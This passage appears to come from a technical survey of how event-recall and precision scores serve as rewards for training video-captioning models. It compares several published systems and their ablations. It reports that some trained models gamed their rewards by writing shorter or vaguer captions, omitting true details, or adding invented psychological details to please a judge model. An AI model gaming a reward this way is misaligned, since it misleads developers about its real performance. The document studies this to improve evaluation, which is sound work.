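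Testing AutoDQ as a reward would require new pairs of captions, with both captions in a pair written by the same model. If two people judged each of 400 pairs, an evaluator could estimate AutoDQ's agreement with each person to within about five percentage points and compare it with how often the two people agreed with each other.

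## What happens when models are trained on event scores

Developers already train captioning models on event scores. In DPO, the score helps choose the pairs of captions the model learns from, and in GRPO it is part of the reward. Most of the trained models score higher on DREAM-1K, but some improved by writing less.

### AutoDQ as a filter for preference pairs

To get preference pairs for Tarsier2, Yuan and colleagues had the model describe each clip twice, once from the original and once from a damaged copy. The description of the original became the preferred caption. In some copies they swapped two of the clip's four segments or reversed a long stretch, which should cause mistakes in the order of events. In others they dropped half the frames or kept only half of the clip, which should cause omissions.

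The damaged copy doesn't always lead to a worse caption. If almost nothing moves in a clip, for example, dropping half its frames changes little. Yuan and colleagues therefore scored both captions with AutoDQ and kept a pair only if

ΔR ≥ 0, ΔP ≥ 0 and ΔR + ΔP ≥ 0.3

where ΔR and ΔP are the preferred caption's lead in event recall and event precision. With a six-event reference and equal precision, the preferred caption would have to cover two more events than the other. They applied the filter to candidates from 150,000 clips and trained on 20,000 of the pairs that passed.

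The filter can discard a pair but can't swap its labels, so a scoring error usually removes some data without teaching the model to prefer the worse caption. The error can still skew which pairs are kept. If the model had written Caption B for the original kitchen clip and Caption A for the damaged copy, the pair would pass, because recall is tied and B leads by 0.3 in precision. If the captions were swapped, the filter would discard a correctly labelled pair.

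To see what each step contributed, Yuan and colleagues trained one version with two captions of the same original clip instead of using damaged clips, and another without the filter. The last column below comes from EventHallusion, where GPT-4 answers questions about a video from the model's description, so it doesn't depend on AutoDQ. All figures are percentages.

| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | F1 | EventHallusion descriptions |
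|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 42.5 | 39.3 | 40.8 | 59.4 |
| DPO with damaged clips and filter | 42.8 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 63.3 |
| DPO without damaged clips | 44.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 60.7 |
| DPO without the filter | 39.9 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 63.5 |

The damaged clips seem to account for the gain in recall, which appears with or without the filter. The filter mainly affects precision. Without it, precision fell below its pre-DPO level, possibly because many of the rejected captions were incomplete and the model learned to write more.

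On EventHallusion, however, the filter made almost no difference, while the damaged clips raised the score by 2.6 points. If the filter had taught the model to invent fewer events, it should have raised this score. It may instead have kept the captions closer to what annotators usually write down. The filter also raised the score for generating captions on TempCompass by 1.5 points and lowered the score for matching captions to videos on Vinoground by 1.8. These differences are small, and another training run might change them.

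### Counting errors against a reference list

*video-SALMONN 2* uses event scores to label the pairs as well as to filter them. The model, which describes both sound and pictures, writes two captions for each training video. GPT-3.5 then compares each caption with a list of *g* reference events and counts the missing events (*m*), the misdescribed events (*d*) and the events absent from the list (*u*). The total error is the sum of a missing rate and a hallucination rate:

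total error = m / g + (d + u) / g

The caption with the lower total error becomes the preferred one.

Because both rates have the same denominator, every mistake adds the same amount to the total error. Misdescribing a listed event adds no more than omitting it, so the score doesn't discourage guessing when details are uncertain. Describing a real event that isn't on the list adds as much as inventing one. Caption A misses two of the six reference events and adds four that aren't listed, so its total error is 100%, the same as for a blank caption. Caption B's total error is 50%.

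The score also makes detail risky. Reporting a true event lowers the total error by 1/*g* if the event is listed and raises it by 1/*g* if it isn't, so reporting it lowers the expected error only if the event is more likely than not to be listed. With AutoDQ's F1, a chance of about 20% is enough for today's models to improve their expected score by reporting the event.

How much harm this does depends on how detailed the references are. Those in the *video-SALMONN 2* test set average 615 words and 34 events for videos of about 51 seconds. One list, for a clip about whale sharks, includes the background music and a website's name in the corner of the picture. References this detailed are less likely to omit a true event than the sixty-word descriptions in DREAM-1K.

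Training took six rounds, each with new caption pairs, because pairs written by an older version of the model stopped being useful after about 1,000 steps. The two captions in a pair had to differ by at least 5 points of total error in the first round, 20 in the second and 23 after that. With 34 reference events, 23 points is about eight events, so an occasional mistake by the judge would rarely reverse the labels, though a consistent penalty for details the reference doesn't list still could.

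The training loss also includes a term that trains the model to reproduce the reference captions. In the first round, total error was slightly higher with this term (33.7%) than without it (32.3%), but the term made later rounds more stable. The term also makes the model more likely to copy the references' style and choice of content, which would lower the measured error even if the captions became no more accurate.

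Total error fell from 50.7% for the original visual model to 22.9% for the final one, a relative reduction of 55%. The 28% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. On a 34-event list, missing events would fall from about eight to three and hallucinated events from about nine to four. Part of the gain came from adding sound and from supervised training before DPO.

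People also preferred the final model's captions. In 180 comparisons among four models, its Elo rating was 1115, against 976 for GPT-4o, 964 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 945 for the original visual model. Total error ranks the models in the same order. Each model was in only about 90 comparisons on average, so the order of the last three is uncertain, but the final model's lead is large. Training on an event score can therefore produce captions that people prefer even though the score penalises unlisted detail, at least when the references are long.

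### Event scores as direct rewards

*VideoCap-R1* trains Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO on 1,500 annotated clips. The model first lists the people and objects in the clip with their attributes and actions, then writes the caption. Its reward has three parts:

reward = format score + thinking score + event score

The thinking score compares the intermediate list with the annotations, weighting action F1 at 0.6 and attribute F1 at 0.4. The event score is the stepped version of event recall described earlier, so it does not penalise unsupported events in the caption.

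On DREAM-1K, recall rose from 26.8% to 34.7% while precision stayed at 33.6%, so F1 rose from 29.8 to 34.2. The ablation suggests that the gain came mainly from the thinking score, although a reward that counts only recall in the finished caption would also be expected to produce this pattern. F1 reached 34.3 with the thinking score alone and only 30.6 with the caption score alone. The caption score helped more on VDC, where it raised accuracy from 39.6% to 43.4% on its own.

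Much of the 4.4-point gain in F1 didn't require reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the same 1,500 clips raised F1 by 3.0 points, to 32.8.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaVid-R1*, used both of AutoDQ's ratios in a GRPO reward:

reward = recall + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × keyword score

The keyword score is the number of listed time-related words in the caption, up to two. If the caption contains any listed speculation-related words, the score is instead minus the number of those words. GPT-3.5 Turbo computes the AutoDQ ratios, as in the original DREAM-1K evaluation.

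The training data include 4,624 captioning examples and about 6,200 questions of various kinds. Some reference captions came from an existing dataset. For the other videos, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the references and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected them, so the reward partly measures agreement with other models.

The full model scored 35.2 on DREAM-1K, compared with 30.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training. But the untrained model scored 34.4 when told to reason before answering, so the prompt alone could explain most of the gain. A version trained only on multiple-choice questions and on guessing blacked-out events, without any captioning examples or event reward, scored 34.7.

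*VidBridge-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, reports that simply combining rewards for question answering and captioning makes a model worse at both, and attributes this to a conflict between the two tasks. An event reward that works for a specialised captioning model may therefore cause problems in a general one.

### Writing less to score more

Chen and colleagues first gave precision and recall equal weight, and the model learned to write very short captions. The table shows the untrained model and versions trained only on captioning examples. VidCapBench is a separate benchmark in which a judge model uses the caption to answer questions. All figures are percentages.

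| Version | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | F1 | VidCapBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 34.0 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 12.1 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 39.4 | 30.5 | 34.4 | 10.6 |
| Equal weights | 48.6 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 10.3 |
| Half weight for precision | 35.6 | 30.6 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
| Half weight and keyword score | 40.4 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 13.0 |

The version that gamed the reward has the highest F1 in the table, above the full model's 35.2, so anyone who looked only at DREAM-1K would choose it. But it has the lowest accuracy on VidCapBench and the lowest precision by that benchmark's own measure, at 44.7% compared with 47.1% for the version with half weight. Its 13-point lead in AutoDQ's precision therefore did not come with greater accuracy on VidCapBench.

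VidCapBench has its own bias toward longer captions, which tend to answer more questions. Still, the equal-weight captions gained no recall to make up for what they left out. The reasoning prompt had a similar effect without any training. According to Chen and colleagues, it made the captions shorter and closer to the DREAM-1K references.

A short calculation shows why the weights matter. Suppose a caption has five events, a six-event reference supports two of them, and the model is certain that one more event happened. Whether it should report the event depends on how likely the annotator was to write it down:

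| Score | Chance needed for the event to pay |
|---|---|
| Recall alone | any chance above 0% |
| Recall plus half of precision | 13% |
| F1 | 18% |
| Recall plus precision | 20% |
| Total error in *video-SALMONN 2* | 50% |

With every score except recall alone, a model can gain by leaving out a true event that annotators rarely mention.

Recall alone, by contrast, never penalises an extra statement, so a model can pad its captions with everything that might be in the reference. The stepped reward in *VideoCap-R1* limits this, because a caption gains nothing more once its recall passes the upper threshold. In that study, response length first fell during training, then rose and levelled off.

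Other methods control padding directly. CuRe deducts points from captions with many more claims than the reference, and CapRL++ and MVRCap, which use questions as rewards, also limit length. *video-SALMONN 2* compares how repetitive the two captions are, because a model can get stuck repeating itself. In the first round, the preferred caption had to be at least one percentage point less repetitive than the other, but later it could be up to one point more repetitive.

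None of these controls prevents a model from leaving out true events. The usual remedy is to give recall more weight, as Chen and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues instead gave precision more than twice the weight of recall in CuRe. This is less risky than it would be with AutoDQ because CuRe still gives half credit for true events missing from the reference.

A model can also raise its score by being vague. If it is 95% sure that a man picks up a gun and 60% sure that the gun is a revolver, "He picks up a gun" has higher expected precision than "He picks up a revolver." A length limit doesn't prevent this, since the vague sentence is no longer than the specific one. Recall penalizes vagueness only when the reference is specific, and questions about details help only if someone has written them.

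*VersaVid-R1* penalizes a related habit, the use of speculative words, but the penalty may have a side effect. A model can avoid it by leaving out a guess or by stating the guess as fact. The keyword score treats both the same, and only the precision term can distinguish them.

Training on grades for whole captions allows a different kind of gaming. *VideoCap-R1* also tried a reward in which Qwen2.5-72B rated captions for completeness and naturalness. The captioning model began to add psychological details that raised its ratings but had little to do with the video. It scored 32.5 on DREAM-1K, compared with 34.2 for the version trained with the event score. VDC's fixed questions did not expose the problem, and the version trained on whole-caption ratings had the highest VDC accuracy of all, at 46.8%.

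### Which errors GRPO cancels

GRPO compares captions of the same video, so some scoring errors have no effect on training. It turns each reward *r* into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes captions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error that lowers every reward in the group by the same amount doesn't change the advantages, because it lowers the mean by that amount too. A judge so strict that it halves every reward doesn't change them either, because the standard deviation also halves.

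A penalty on extra detail doesn't cancel, because it affects only the captions that contain the detail. Suppose a group consists of Caption B, Caption A, a caption that adds one of A's three extra true events to B, and another that adds two. All four cover the same four reference events and make the same false claim about drinking. The table shows their advantages when the reward is AutoDQ's F1. The last two columns assume that the annotator also wrote down a seventh event that never happened and that no caption mentions.

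| Caption | F1 | Advantage | F1 with false reference event | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.727 | +1.41 | 0.667 | +1.41 |
| B and one true event | 0.667 | +0.37 | 0.615 | +0.38 |
| B and two true events | 0.615 | −0.51 | 0.571 | −0.51 |
| A | 0.571 | −1.27 | 0.533 | −1.27 |

The false reference event lowers every score by four to six points, but the advantages hardly change. The three events missing from the reference have a much larger effect. Training makes the least complete caption more likely and the most complete one less likely, even though all the additions are true.

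Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small penalty. If the gaps between the four rewards were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same. When the captions in a group differ mainly in how much unlisted detail they include, even a mild discount for that detail can determine what the model learns. If they also differ in how many events they invent or omit, those differences can outweigh the discount.

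When a reference is incomplete, the penalty on details it doesn't list almost always favours shorter captions, so this bias doesn't average out over thousands of videos as random mistakes would.

The false reference event would no longer cancel out if one caption in the group repeated the annotator's mistake, because that caption would get a higher reward than the others for a hallucination. This should be rare when a person wrote the reference, but more likely when a similar model wrote it.

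The same cancelling can help control gaming. In *VersaVid-R1*, including two time-related words in a caption adds 0.4 to the reward, as much as raising recall by 40 percentage points. The incentive is strong at first, but once every caption in a group contains two such words, the captions all get the same bonus and it no longer affects training.

### How much of CuRe's gain is accuracy?

CuRe was designed to reduce the penalty on true detail, and Gao and colleagues tested its parts separately. They further trained a supervised model with a reward for whole captions, CuRe's base ratios, or the full calibrated reward. The table gives their DREAM-1K results in per cent and two estimates calculated from them. The estimated number of events per caption assumes 6.3 reference events per clip and a one-to-one match between supported events.

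| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 (calculated) | Events per caption (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.7 | 7.8 |
| Whole-caption reward | 36.53 | 38.35 | 37.4 | 6.6 |
| Base claim reward | 42.03 | 35.99 | 38.8 | 5.4 |
| Full CuRe | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.4 | 4.7 |

Full CuRe raised precision by almost 17 points and lowered recall by 2.5. By the estimate, the number of events per caption fell from nearly eight to fewer than five, while the number supported by the reference barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.3. The model therefore learned to leave out about three unsupported events per clip.

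The captions became much more accurate if those events were false, but only closer to what annotators record if they were true. DREAM-1K scores don't show which happened, because measured precision rises with both true precision and the recorded share.

Of the two rewards based on claims, the base reward calculates precision without the reference. The rise in DREAM-1K precision from 31.37% to 42.03% with this reward is therefore reasonable evidence of greater accuracy, although the model could also have learned to avoid true events that the verifier often misses. The discount in the full reward encourages the model to leave out events missing from the reference but gives it no new reason to be truthful, so the further gain of 6.2 points probably comes mostly from a better fit to the references.

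On VCapsBench, the inconsistency rate (the share of wrong answers) fell from 16.81% to 13.78%. This suggests that CuRe did make the captions more accurate, but the change is much smaller than the one on DREAM-1K. If we treat the share of answers that weren't wrong as a rough measure of true precision, precision rose from 83% to 86%. The recorded share would then have risen from about 38% to 56%, and most of the gain on DREAM-1K would come from fit.

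This estimate is crude, because VCapsBench uses different videos and includes static details that AutoDQ ignores. But for accuracy to explain the whole gain, true precision must have risen by 54%, which would require at least 35% of the supervised model's events to have been false to begin with. An evaluator could settle the question by auditing rejected events, as proposed earlier, in captions from before and after training.

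A better fit to the references has some value, since many readers would prefer a caption that doesn't list every small movement. CuRe's training references came from Gemini, so the model can't simply have memorised the habits of DREAM-1K's annotators. But the trained model may be worse for someone who needs a complete record of a video, even though its F1 is higher.

CuRe's F1 of 41.4 is above the 40.1 that the DREAM-1K leaderboard lists for the September 2024 version of Tarsier2-7B, but below the 42.0 that Yuan and colleagues report for the final model. Tarsier2 has higher recall, at 41.1%, while CuRe has higher precision. Changing the judge could easily shift scores by this much, so these figures aren't enough to tell which model is better.

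### Testing with the score used in training

When a model is trained on a score, a higher result on that score shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the captions improved. The equal-weight version of *VersaVid-R1* is the clearest example, since it used the same kind of score and the same judge model in training and testing.

Testing with a different judge from the one used in training is a partial safeguard. In one experiment, *video-SALMONN 2* used the small open model Qwen3-4B to label the first round of training pairs and GPT-3.5 to test the result. Total error was 33.7%, the same as when GPT-3.5 did both, so the gain in that round doesn't depend on quirks of GPT-3.5. But both judges counted unlisted events as hallucinations, so changing the judge couldn't show whether the model had learned to leave out true details.

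A test with a different method is more informative. On its own benchmark, *video-SALMONN 2* has a total error 8.3 points lower than GPT-4o's, but the two are about equal on the detailed captions in VDC, at 46.1% and 46.3% accuracy. Training on the benchmark's own score could explain why *video-SALMONN 2* leads there but not on VDC. Sound could also explain it, because about 18% of the benchmark's reference events are audible and GPT-4o received only the pictures.

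Captions can also be tested by using them to answer questions about the videos. On the Video-MME benchmark, GPT-4o answered 65.9% of questions correctly from *video-SALMONN 2*'s captions alone and 64.3% from its own. Sound may have helped here too, but a model that had only learned to omit unlisted events would probably have done worse.

Human comparisons can separate the effect of training from these other differences if both captions come from the same model, before and after training. The raters would need to watch the video, and the results should include caption length to show whether the model became more accurate or simply wrote less. An evaluator could also collect a second set of references from people who did not contribute to the training data. If precision rose against the original references but not the new ones, the model would have learned the original annotators' habits.
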